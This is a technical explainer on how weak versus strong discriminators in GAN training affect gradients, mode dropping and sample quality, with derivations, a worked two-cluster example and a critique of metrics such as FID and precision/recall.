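# Weak and strong discriminators in GAN training: effects on mode coverage and sample quality

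## What does it mean for a discriminator to be weak or strong?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a method for training a neural network to produce new data that resemble a given collection, usually of images. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples. The discriminator receives both real examples and generated samples and gives each a score, usually the probability that it is real. The networks train in turns. The discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce samples that score higher. After training, users keep the generator and discard the discriminator. GANs led image generation until the early 2020s, when they were overtaken by diffusion models, which produce an image by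 removing noise in many steps.

GANs often reproduce part of the data well and leave out the rest. Since at least 2018, researchers have disagreed about how powerful the discriminator should be to prevent this, and about how its power affects the realism of the samples.

### The game and the generator's gradient

Write p for the probability density of the real data, q for the density of the generator's samples, G(z) for the sample that the generator makes from noise z, and D(x) for the discriminator's probability that x is real. Both networks share one objective:

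min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E_{x∼p}[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average. The first term is high when the discriminator assigns high probabilities to real examples, and the second is high when it assigns low probabilities to generated samples. Training the discriminator raises V, while training the generator lowers V through the second term only.

Suppose the generator stays fixed and the discriminator can be any function whatever. The problem then splits into a separate one at each point x: choose the number D(x) that maximises p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)). Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

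D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The perfect discriminator D* equals one half where the data density p and the generator density q match, and it approaches 1 where real data are common and generated samples are rare. Substituting D* into the objective gives V = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p, q), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is 0 for identical distributions and log 2, about 0.69, for distributions with no overlap. The generator therefore minimizes V against a perfect discriminator by matching the data distribution exactly.

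For example, suppose the data form two equal clusters, A and B, and the generator reproduces A perfectly but never produces B. Generated samples are twice as dense on A as real ones, so D* is 1/3 on A and 1 on B. The divergence is about 0.22, and a perfect discriminator detects the missing cluster.

The generator may not be able to make use of that, because training never updates it directly from real data. By the chain rule, each sample x = G(z) contributes to the generator's update a product of three factors: the sensitivity of the loss to the score, the gradient of the score with respect to x, and the effect of the generator's parameters on x. The gradient of the score gives the direction in which a small change to the sample would raise its score, and it is computed only at points the generator already produces. In the example, all of these points lie in A, so the score of 1 on B is part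 of the discriminator's objective but not of the generator's update.

Asking which differences between p and q a discriminator can detect is different from asking what gradient it supplies at the generator's samples. Much of the dispute over weak and strong discriminators comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

The first of the three factors depends on the generator's loss. Three versions are standard:

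- Original: minimise E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))].
- Non-saturating: minimise −E_z[log D(G(z))].
- Wasserstein: minimise −E_z[f(G(z))], where f is a critic, a discriminator whose score is not a probability.

If D is computed by applying the logistic function to a raw score s, the derivatives of the original and non-saturating losses with respect to s are −D and −(1 − D). Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects crude samples, so D is near 0. The original loss then gives almost no gradient, while the non-saturating loss gives nearly its maximum, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it. In the Wasserstein version, the derivative with respect to the raw score is always −1. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) trained the critic f to maximise its average on real data minus its average on generated data, among functions whose slope nowhere exceeds a fixed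 bound (their Lipschitz constant). With a bound of 1, the maximum is the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, which is the least work (mass times distance) needed to turn one distribution into the other.

### Capacity and other limits

The formula for D* assumes a discriminator of unlimited capacity, where capacity is the range of functions a network can represent. Doan, Monteiro and colleagues (2018), in *On-line Adaptative Curriculum Learning for GANs*, measure capacity by the number of parameters, which is a rough proxy because depth and layer type also matter. A finite network can at best reach the highest V within its own set of functions, so the difference it measures between the real and generated distributions is at most the true one. In the extreme case where a discriminator can only output one half, V equals −log 4 whatever the generator produces.

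A small receptive field can weaken a discriminator, as can limited capacity. The receptive field is the region of an image that can influence a single score. A network that scores small patches separately and averages the results can respond to texture but not to the arrangement of a whole face, however many parameters it has.

Another way to restrict a discriminator is to bound its slope. Arjovsky and colleagues did this by clipping every weight of the critic to the range −0.01 to 0.01, which they called a "clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) observe in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that clipped networks make up only a subset of the functions with bounded slope, and that the subset depends on the architecture, so clipping reduces capacity as well as slope. Later methods penalise steep gradients directly, which allows a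 large network to have a gentle slope.

Adding noise to the inputs blurs both the real and the generated distribution, which hides fine differences and makes the two overlap more. Finally, a discriminator can be weak because it has had too little training. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator update per generator update, and Arjovsky and colleagues used five. A large network with too few updates lags behind the generator and may separate real from generated samples no better than a small one.

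From here on, "weak" and "strong" refer only to low and high capacity. Other ways of limiting a discriminator, such as noisy inputs, a bounded slope, a narrow receptive field or few updates, are named explicitly. So are other ways of strengthening it, such as longer training or richer inputs like a whole batch of images at once. The distinction matters most for smoothness, meaning how slowly the output changes as the input changes. Small networks are often smooth, but a one-layer discriminator with very large weights is weak and its output still changes abruptly near the decision boundary.

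### Modes, coverage and quality

A mode is a region where the data are concentrated, such as one cluster of points or one kind of image. Mode coverage is the share of modes that a generator produces, and mode dropping is the failure to produce some of them. Mode collapse is the severe case, in which nearly all samples come from one or a few modes. Sample quality, or fidelity, is how closely individual samples resemble real data. A generator can have high sample quality and almost no mode coverage, for example if it produces the same realistic portrait every time.

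Coverage is easiest to measure when the experimenter has chosen the modes. The usual toy dataset is a grid of narrow Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters in the plane, commonly five rows of five. A smaller variant has eight clusters in a ring. A generated point typically counts as good if it lies within three standard deviations of a cluster's centre, and a mode counts as covered if it has at least one good point. The share of good points measures quality. Stacked-MNIST applies the same idea to images. Each image puts three random handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into its red, green and blue channels, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 modes. A separately trained classifier reads the digits in each generated image, and the experimenter counts the distinct combinations. Both mode counts ignore proportions, so a mode with one sample counts the same as a mode with its correct share of samples.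 The classifier also assigns digits to smudged images, so the Stacked-MNIST count can include modes that the generator renders badly.

Photo datasets have no such list of modes. GAN research often uses CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), ImageNet (about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes), LSUN-Bedrooms and FFHQ, a set of high-resolution portraits. A single class can contain many modes, since one dog breed appears in many poses and settings. Researchers therefore use a pretrained network to convert each real and generated image into a vector of features, then compare the two sets of vectors.

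The most widely reported comparison is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It uses the features of Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and reduces each cloud to its mean μ and covariance Σ:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. FID combines quality and coverage in one number, so one cannot tell from a bad score which of the two is at fault.

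*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) measures sample quality and mode coverage separately. It draws a ball around each real feature vector that reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour, with k usually 3, and does the same for each generated vector using its generated neighbours. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall inside at least one real ball. Recall is the share of real samples that fall inside at least one generated ball. On a toy mixture with five real modes, recall equalled the fraction of modes covered, and precision fell only when the generator added modes that the data lacked.

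This design is sensitive to outliers, because an isolated point has distant neighbours and therefore a very large ball. In 2020, Naeem and colleagues proposed density and coverage, two metrics that use balls around real samples only. Density is the number of real balls that contain a generated sample, divided by k and averaged over all generated samples. Coverage, in this narrower sense, is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated sample.

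### How far to trust the numbers

Work since 2025 has found faults in all of these metrics. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran six fidelity metrics and six diversity metrics through fourteen simple checks on artificial data, and every metric failed many of them. In two of the checks, the generator lost nine of ten modes. Recall passed when the modes vanished one after another but failed when all nine lost samples at the same time. This fits its definition, because a few leftover samples with wide balls still cover a mode. Coverage passed both checks. All six diversity metrics failed a check for mode collapse in which one broad generated cluster replaced two real ones. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics can establish that a model is good in absolute terms.

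In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) scored genuine ImageNet photographs as if a generator had made them, and recall came to about 0.5 with k = 1. Their other tests found the opposite error. Precision and recall both stayed at 1.00 when they added enough noise to visibly degrade 5,000 images. *CADMA* (2026) likewise finds that recall-style metrics can be high for a generator that covers the data poorly.

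*A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to reducing a curve to its two extreme values. In theory, two distributions that cover the same region have perfect precision and recall even if they spread their mass across it quite differently. The full curve records the trade-off between the extremes, and each point on it equals the smallest weighted error that any classifier can achieve in separating real samples from generated ones. The metrics, like the discriminators they help to judge, are therefore limited by the set of classifiers used. Sampling error aside, restricting that set can only raise the smallest error, so a crude metric overstates how well the generator matches the data.

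FID has different weaknesses. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) optimised 512 images of visual noise to match ImageNet's feature mean and covariance, and they scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs. FID also depends heavily on sample size. When Chen compared real CIFAR-10 features with other real CIFAR-10 features, FID was 24.3 with 2,000 samples in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. Very low scores are also a poor guide to realism. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ImageNet's own validation images score 1.68 and that many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower, although the generated images can still be distinguished from real ones. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews evidence that FID can mislead on FFHQ, a dataset of portraits, because FID's features come from a network trained on ImageNet's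 classes.

In an older class-by-class analysis of BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found a good FID but very low recall, and so poor coverage, for lemons and broccoli. Images in these classes vary little, so a generator can miss much of the variation without making its FID much worse.

These metrics can still be used to compare discriminators, but only within one experiment, with the same features and the same number of samples, and FID alone is poor evidence about modes. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) proposes a correction that caps the influence of any single sample and calibrates the scores, so that replacing a tenth of the samples with bad ones should lower the score by a tenth. Experiments from before 2025 could not use this correction.

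### Trading coverage for quality without a discriminator

Even a sound metric leaves a problem of interpretation, because users can exchange coverage for quality after training is over. StyleGAN, a GAN known for its portraits, first maps the input noise to an intermediate vector w and then builds the image from w. Truncation pulls each such vector towards the average w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the samples unchanged, while ψ = 0 makes every sample essentially the same average face. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues varied ψ on a single trained generator and found high precision and zero recall at ψ = 0. As ψ increased, precision fell and recall rose, without any involvement from the discriminator or any change to the generator's weights.

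They also compared four StyleGAN setups that differed in truncation and training time. Two had almost the same FID, but one produced good portraits with limited variety, while the other produced more varied images, nearly all of them broken. Recall also has a flaw. When they used a variant of truncation that replaced a random subset of the vectors with the average, recall rose slightly, even though the generator was now repeating one face. Some metrics also respond differently to truncation than others. When Sykes and colleagues repeated the experiment with StyleGAN2, the curve derived from Kynkäänniemi's metric behaved very differently from the one derived from coverage.

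A change to the discriminator that raises recall but lowers precision may only move the model along a trade-off that was already available. A better model improves one without lowering the other. Single measurements are also noisy. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw StyleGAN's FID vary by up to 14% in either direction between consecutive training iterations, and they compared training methods by the best combinations of precision and recall that each run reached.

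### The claim

The best-known argument for weak discriminators comes from Doan and colleagues. They argue that low-capacity discriminators are smoother and offer only a "general coarse grained view of the modes map", which pushes the generator to cover more of the data, while highly expressive discriminators ensure sample quality. They also connect weakness with output entropy, a measure of the discriminator's uncertainty that is highest when it outputs a probability of one half. In their account, a strong discriminator that fully separates the modes gives the generator no gradient towards the missing ones, and a weak discriminator that partly confuses the modes may restore that gradient. They do not recommend using a weak discriminator alone, because the samples must still resemble the data, and they trained one generator against several discriminators of different sizes.

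The claim is disputed. A discriminator too coarse to separate the modes may also be too coarse to detect that some are missing, in which case the generator is not penalized for omitting them. Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier argued that modes collapse because the best generator against a fixed discriminator puts all its samples on the highest-scoring points, and that training the discriminator to its optimum at every step makes this impossible. Their argument concerns the discriminator's updates and the bound on its slope rather than its capacity, so it does not contradict Doan and colleagues outright, but it attributes missing modes to a discriminator that has not been trained enough to keep up with the generator.

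## Why can a strong discriminator fail to lead the generator to a missing mode?

A discriminator that perfectly separates real from generated samples can be flat around every generated sample, which leaves the generator no direction to move in. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) developed this argument in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* to explain why the generator's updates got worse in practice as the discriminator got better, even though in theory the discriminator should be trained as close to its optimum as possible before each generator update.

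### The perfect discriminator

The argument starts from the shapes of the distributions of generated and real images. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 output values but only 100 inputs, so its images can fill at most a 100-dimensional surface in the space of all images. Arjovsky and Bottou prove this for networks built from the usual layers. The outputs lie on manifolds (smooth curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts) with no more dimensions than the noise. If the noise has fewer dimensions than the image space, the outputs occupy zero volume in that space. Real images also seem to occupy a very thin subset of all possible arrangements of pixels, but Arjovsky and Bottou support this with evidence rather than proof.

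Suppose the data and generated distributions lie on separate regions a distance δ apart. If each region is thickened by δ/3, the two still do not touch, so some smooth function equals 1 throughout the thickened data region and 0 throughout the thickened generated region. This function makes no errors as a discriminator, but it is constant in a small ball around every sample, so its gradient there is exactly zero.

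The result still holds if the regions cross. Two curves drawn at random in the plane may cross at isolated points, but they do not run along each other, because the slightest random shift would separate them. Manifolds in higher dimensions behave the same way, and a distribution spread continuously over its manifold puts zero probability on the intersection. A perfect discriminator therefore still exists, and its gradient is zero at almost every sample. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum of log 2 however close the manifolds lie, so it is the same for a generator that almost matches the data as for one that produces static.

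No trained network equals the perfect discriminator D*, so Arjovsky and Bottou also bound the generator's gradient for an approximation D. They measure the error of D by how far its values and its gradients depart from those of D* at the worst point. If this error is below ε, and M bounds the root-mean-square sensitivity of the samples to the generator's parameters θ, then under the original loss

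‖∇_θ E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]‖ < M · ε / (1 − ε)

By the chain rule, each generated sample contributes to the generator's gradient the gradient of D times the sample's sensitivity to the generator's parameters, divided by 1 − D. The optimal discriminator D* and its gradient are both zero at generated samples. If D and its gradient are within ε of those of D*, the gradient of D is at most ε and 1 − D is at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the generator's gradient is at most about 1% of M, the bound on the sensitivity, and it goes to zero as the discriminator improves.

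A discriminator can be perfectly accurate without being close enough to D* for this bound to apply. For example, one that outputs 0.4 on every generated sample and 0.6 on every real one classifies them all correctly, but it is far from D* and its slope may still help train the generator. A network also computes its probability from a raw score and never outputs exactly 0, so the probability can be almost flat while the raw score still has a slope that the non-saturating loss can use.

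To test the theory, Arjovsky and Bottou trained DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN for images, for 1, 10 or 25 epochs (passes through the data). They then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. This happened even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose samples were remarkably good. Under the original loss, the norm of the generator's gradient fell by five orders of magnitude "in the best case" after 4,000 discriminator iterations.

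This experiment varied how long the discriminator trained, not its capacity, so it bears on strong discriminators only indirectly.

### What the non-saturating loss does instead

Arjovsky and Bottou also derived what the non-saturating loss, which most GANs use, amounts to when the discriminator is optimal. At the generator's current parameters, the gradient equals that of

KL(q‖p) − 2·JSD(q, p)

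where KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p) over generated samples. The minus sign means that the second term pushes the two distributions apart, which the authors consider a fault in the update. The first term penalises unrealistic samples heavily and missing modes lightly. If the generator reproduces all but 1% of the data in the right proportions, KL(q‖p) is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. If it misses half of the data, the cost is log 2, about 0.69. A single region where the generator produces samples and the data have none makes the cost infinite. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the divergence in the other order, KL(p‖q), which is infinite whenever the generator misses any part of the data.

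Arjovsky and Bottou say this explains why GANs produce good-looking samples and drop modes. But the derivation assumes that both distributions have densities, whereas the theorems on perfect discriminators concern distributions that barely overlap. The derivation therefore does not describe what happens when the discriminator separates the samples perfectly.

The authors predict unstable updates for the non-saturating loss, −log D. Its gradient is the gradient of D divided by D, and near a perfect discriminator both are close to zero. If the errors in both are independent Gaussian noise, the ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails give it infinite variance. The authors concede that the independence assumption is too strong, and Gaussian noise around zero would also make some of the discriminator's probabilities negative. The DCGAN experiment is better evidence. With the non-saturating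 loss, the gradients grew larger and noisier as the new discriminator trained, except when the DCGAN had already converged, and updates using these gradients clearly lowered sample quality.

### Vanishing gradients for a single missing mode

The discussion so far assumed that the discriminator could tell every generated sample from the data. This is often untrue when a generator drops modes, because it still matches part of the data well. Che, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*, attribute missing modes partly to the generator rarely producing samples near them, so it receives few gradients there. They also argue that the discriminator tends to assign high probabilities near both covered and missing modes, so the gradient doesn't push the generator from one to the other. In their example with a major and a minor mode, the gradient pushes most samples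 towards the major mode, and only samples already very close to the minor mode move towards it.

The generator can also fail when the discriminator scores the missing mode much higher than the covered one, as in the earlier example of clusters A and B. To put numbers on that example, let the data be ½N(−3, 0.25) + ½N(3, 0.25), two clusters on a line. The second number is the variance, so each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5. The generator produces only the left cluster, N(−3, 0.25). The raw score of the optimal discriminator is its log-odds, the logarithm of D*/(1 − D*), which equals log(p/q):

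log-odds(x) = log(½ + ½·exp(24x))

Here exp(24x) is the height of the right-hand bell curve at x divided by the height of the left-hand one. Differentiating gives

slope(x) = 24 · sigmoid(24x), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

| Position x | Distance from the generator's centre, in standard deviations | D*(x) | Slope of the log-odds | Generated samples to the right of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
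| −3 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1 in 2 |
| −1.5 | 3 | 0.33 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 740 |
| −0.5 | 5 | 0.33 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0 | 6 | 0.50 | 12 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 3 | 12 | 1.00 | 24 | practically none |

At x = −3 the discriminator's probability of one third correctly indicates an excess of generated samples. But the probability is the same wherever the generator's samples fall, so it gives no direction in which to move them. Nearly all of the rise in probability, from 0.34 to 0.98, occurs between x = −0.2 and x = 0.2, and only about one generated sample in a hundred million lands to the right of −0.2. The average slope over the generator's samples is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and almost all of that comes from samples so rare that ten million draws would probably include none of them.

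Changing the generator's loss does not help. At x = −3, the original loss multiplies the slope by one third and the non-saturating loss multiplies it by two thirds, but there is no slope there, so the gradient is zero with either loss.

The generator would get a much stronger gradient toward the right cluster if it matched none of the data. If the left cluster is removed from the data, leaving only N(3, 0.25), and the generator stays at −3, the log-odds become exactly 24x. Their slope is 24 everywhere, and the non-saturating loss passes almost all of it to the generator. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) likewise show in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* that this loss keeps a strong gradient for two widely separated Gaussians even when the discriminator is optimal. Putting the left cluster back reduces the slope at −3 from 24 to about 10⁻³⁰, because the density ratio there depends almost entirely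 on the cluster that the generator already covers.

Welfert, Kurri and colleagues (2023) give a very similar example in *Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses*. The data form clusters at 1 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the generator matches the cluster at 4. In their plots, the optimal discriminator and the non-saturating loss are both flat where the generator's samples lie.

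How flat depends on how far apart the modes are. For two equal clusters with centres a distance d apart and standard deviation s, the slope at the covered centre is

(d/s²) · sigmoid(−d²/(2s²))

This gives about 6 × 10⁻²¹ for Welfert and colleagues' example. In another of their examples, the clusters lie at 2 and 3 with standard deviations of 0.5, and the slope at the covered centre is about 0.5. Under the original loss, the samples nearest the uncovered cluster instead receive gradients so steep that they can overshoot it. An optimal discriminator can therefore lead a generator to a neighbouring mode that overlaps the one it covers, but the gradient shrinks rapidly towards zero as the distance between the modes grows.

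### Why finite data make it worse

The one-third probability assumes that the discriminator has access to both densities. In practice it learns from samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that a stronger discriminator detects differences more easily but needs more samples and makes optimisation harder.

Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, start from the observation that two finite sets of samples from continuous distributions share no point, with probability 1, even if the distributions are identical. A sufficiently flexible discriminator can therefore assign 1 to every real training example and 0 to every generated one, whatever the distance between the distributions. Sinn and Rawat (2017), in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence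 in Generative Adversarial Network training*, give the formula for the discriminator that is optimal on a finite sample:

d_n(x) = (number of real examples at x) / (number of real and generated samples at x)

The objective leaves the discriminator's value arbitrary away from the samples. Sinn and Rawat conclude that the finite sample is the main reason gradients vanish, and a simpler one than the geometry of manifolds. The best generator against this discriminator only has to reproduce the training examples from the noise values used in training, and it is not guaranteed to match the data distribution on new noise.

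In the two-cluster example, real and generated points would be mixed together around −3. A discriminator that fits them all outputs 1 at the real points and 0 at the generated ones, so it no longer indicates how much generated samples outnumber real ones there, let alone where the missing cluster is.

A discriminator can fit the points one by one only if it is large enough. Thanh-Tung and colleagues consider a discriminator that assigns at least ½ + ε/2 to each real example and at most ½ − ε/2 to each generated one. They prove that a network with one hidden layer can do this if its number of parameters grows in proportion to the dimension of the data times the total number of samples. They estimate that real datasets require between a few million and hundreds of millions of parameters, comparable to the discriminators in use at the time.

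More data did not solve the problem in a small experiment. The discriminator had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 10,000 iterations on samples from two Gaussians. Even with a larger sample, it learned a function very different from the theoretical optimum. Fitting every point in a larger sample takes more parameters, so this result concerns a network that was still large enough for its data.

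A discriminator that separates individual points can also have gradients that are too large. If its output must differ by at least ε between a real point and a generated one, the average slope between them is at least ε divided by their distance. With ε = 0.5 and a distance of 0.01, the slope is at least 50, and it grows without limit as the points approach each other. The generator's update averages the gradients of a batch, so one such pair can outweigh the rest and pull many samples towards a single real example. Thanh-Tung and colleagues regard this as a cause of visible mode collapse.

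More recent experiments showed the same instability, and removing it was not enough to recover every mode. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) reports that training on Stacked-MNIST diverged, and the gradients at generated images exploded, when the discriminator's gradients were penalized only at real images. Adding the same penalty at generated images made training stable, but with the classic loss the generator still covered only 693 of the 1,000 modes. With the same two penalties and a relativistic loss, which scores real and generated images against each other in pairs, the generator covered all 1,000.

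### What the argument needs

The argument assumes a discriminator close to its optimum, which ordinary training may not produce. Fedus and colleagues tested this on a thought experiment from the Wasserstein GAN paper, in which the data and the generator's samples lie on parallel lines. The distributions do not overlap, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence provides no useful gradient, yet a GAN with the non-saturating loss moved its samples onto the data. In related experiments with data along a line in a higher-dimensional space, five discriminator updates per generator update did not make the gradients vanish. With 100 updates the fit was worse than with 1, 5 or 10, and a gradient penalty reduced the damage. These experiments show that GANs can learn when the distributions do not overlap. They are weaker evidence about missing modes, because the data had only one mode.

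Thanh-Tung and colleagues give a reason a few discriminator updates might be safe. As generated samples approach real ones, the discriminator needs more steps to separate them, so a fixed number of updates at a fixed learning rate cannot keep it optimal. Their proof covers only the linear case.

This failure also requires a discriminator that is free to change abruptly. In *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2019) distinguish vanishing gradients from uninformative ones, whose direction carries no information about where the real data are. The value of the unrestricted optimum D* at each point depends only on the densities there, so distant data cannot influence it. When the researchers trained unrestricted discriminators on toy data, the gradients often pointed in seemingly random directions that changed with the training settings.

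When the critic's slope is bounded, its score can be high at one place and low at another only if it changes gradually in between. In the two-cluster example, the critic f(x) = x is optimal for the Wasserstein distance with a slope bound of 1, so the slope at −3 is 1 instead of 10⁻³⁰. This critic pushes every sample to the right, including the half that should stay, so later updates have to correct for that. Zhou and colleagues tried a similar setup with two real Gaussians in the plane and a fixed generated one close to one of them. When they penalized the steepest slope, the gradient at each generated sample pointed towards some real sample under all four losses they tried. That real sample need not belong to the missing mode, and because the generator was fixed, the test did not show whether the generator would eventually cover both modes.

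The argument also requires little overlap, as the formula for the slope at a covered centre shows. Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs increases the overlap, which weakens the argument.

High capacity alone does not make the gradient vanish. In *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021) argue that earlier analyses let the discriminator take any values, which leaves its gradient undefined on finite data. A real discriminator is a neural network trained by gradient descent, and its architecture determines the values it takes between samples. They prove that for common architectures the trained discriminator is unique and differentiable almost everywhere, even in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Its gradient can be useful even when the loss, viewed as a divergence between the samples, is constant.

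They then moved a cloud of points, initially Gaussian, towards eight Gaussian clusters. With an infinitely wide discriminator, the Wasserstein-style loss and no bound on the discriminator's slope, the points matched the target perfectly. This is strong evidence against the idea that a large discriminator must give poor gradients. However, the discriminator had only limited training at each step, and the points moved individually instead of through a generator network. The experiment also did not start with a generator settled on one mode, so it did not test whether such a discriminator could lead a generator from that mode to the missing ones.

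Even a good gradient may not be enough, because the generator itself is limited. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) traces mode dropping to data that fall into separate pieces. A continuous generator fed noise from one connected region produces one connected set of samples. To cover two separate modes, it must also produce samples in the gap between them, and a discriminator that penalises those samples can push the generator to drop a mode.

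Sinn and Rawat list the discriminator's limited capacity and stopping its training early among the reasons practical GANs may avoid vanishing gradients. A discriminator that cannot fit every sample only approximates the optimal one, and may still have some slope where the optimal one is flat. They add that the right limit is hard to find.

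## Why might a weak discriminator give smoother and more useful feedback?

A discriminator too simple to match the optimal one can have a slope where the optimal one is flat. In the two-cluster example, the data lie at −3 and 3, and the generator produces only the left cluster. If we replace the optimal discriminator with the two-parameter D(x) = sigmoid(wx + b) and train it to its own optimum, w is about 0.76. Its log-odds, wx + b, are a straight line with that slope everywhere, including at −3, where the optimal discriminator's slope is about 10⁻³⁰. The line has to be higher at the right cluster than at the left, so it cannot be flat at either.

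Doan and colleagues rely on this kind of slope. They say weak discriminators are smooth, represent the modes coarsely and have high entropy. A large network can also have each of these properties, and none guarantees a useful gradient.

### Smoothness and the number of parameters

The gradient norm ‖∇f(x)‖ is the steepest rate at which a discriminator's output f changes as its input moves away from x. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number C for which

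|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs. For a differentiable function, it equals the largest gradient norm anywhere. Calculating it exactly for a neural network is intractable, so Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bound it from both sides. The largest gradient norm at the training examples gives a lower bound. The upper bound is a product over the layers:

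C ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖

Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The bound depends on how large the weights are, and even a network with few parameters can have large weights. The two-parameter discriminator's probability is steepest where D = ½. Its slope there is w/4, which is 0.19 for w = 0.76 and 1,000 for w = 4,000.

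Training can produce such large weights. If every real sample lies to the right of every generated one, raising w always improves the discriminator's objective, so w grows for as long as training continues. Even the weakest discriminator therefore becomes steep when generated samples are easy to separate from the data.

Large networks can also be smooth. A textbook, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), explains that very large networks typically have small weights, and so tend to have a Lipschitz constant that does not depend on their size. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman, 2023) measured the slopes of image classifiers of increasing width, trained on CIFAR images with up to 20% of the labels randomly changed. The average slope at the training images rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit every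 label, and then fell, so beyond that size larger networks were smoother. These classifiers had a fixed training set, whereas a discriminator receives new generated samples at every step, so the peak may occur at a different size for a GAN or not appear at all.

A network's slope also depends on how long it has trained. Khromov and Singh trained one network with 256 hidden units per layer and another with 65,536. During training, the largest gradient norm at the training examples grew 63-fold in the narrow network and 40-fold in the wide one.

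This growth helps explain why networks tend to fit coarse structure first. A discriminator needs an average slope of only 0.03 to raise its probability from 0.4 to 0.6 between two cluster centres 6 units apart, but a slope of 20 to do the same between a real and a generated point 0.01 apart. A network that starts almost flat and steepens gradually can separate the clusters long before it can separate the neighbouring points. The same applies to strong discriminators. Doan and colleagues trained three discriminators of different sizes together and describe all three as moving from a coarse to a fine-grained representation of the data.

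Smoothness alone does not help the generator, since a constant function is perfectly smooth but has zero gradient. When Doan and colleagues gave their weak discriminator tanh activations, its gradient norm was the most uniform of the three types they tried, but it was very small and the results were very poor.

The gradient norm of the probability can also mislead. If s is the raw score, then

∇D = D(1 − D) · ∇s

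The slope of the discriminator's probability is near zero wherever the discriminator is certain, even if its score is steep. When all the data lie at 3, the slope of the optimal probability at −3 is about 10⁻³⁰, but the non-saturating loss gives the generator almost the full score slope of 24.

### A coarse view from noise

Blurring the data also gives the discriminator a coarse view, without any change to its capacity. Return to the generator that covers only the left cluster, and add Gaussian noise of variance 8.75 to every real and generated sample before the discriminator receives it. Variances add, so each cluster's variance rises from 0.25 to 9 and its standard deviation from 0.5 to 3. The optimal discriminator for the blurred distributions has

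log-odds(x) = log(½ + ½·exp(2x/3))

slope(x) = (2/3) · sigmoid(2x/3)

At x = −3 the slope is (2/3)·sigmoid(−2), or about 0.08. It is positive, so it points towards the missing mode, and it is more than 10²⁸ times as large as before.

Arjovsky and Bottou show that when noise of variance σ² is added to both real and generated samples, an optimal discriminator's gradient moves each generated sample towards real data and away from other generated samples. A point at distance r from the sample has a weight proportional to exp(−r²/(2σ²)). With σ² = 8.75, a real point 6 units away has 13% of the weight of one right beside the sample. With σ² = 0.25, that fraction falls to 5 × 10⁻³². They also recommend passing noisy samples through the discriminator when computing the generator's update, so that the update reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the noisy real and generated distributions.

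Like the Wasserstein critic, this discriminator pushes every sample to the right, but not equally. The slope is 0.14 at −2 and 0.04 at −4, so the first update both moves the cluster towards the missing mode and stretches it in that direction. Whether the samples eventually split into two groups depends on later updates and on the generator.

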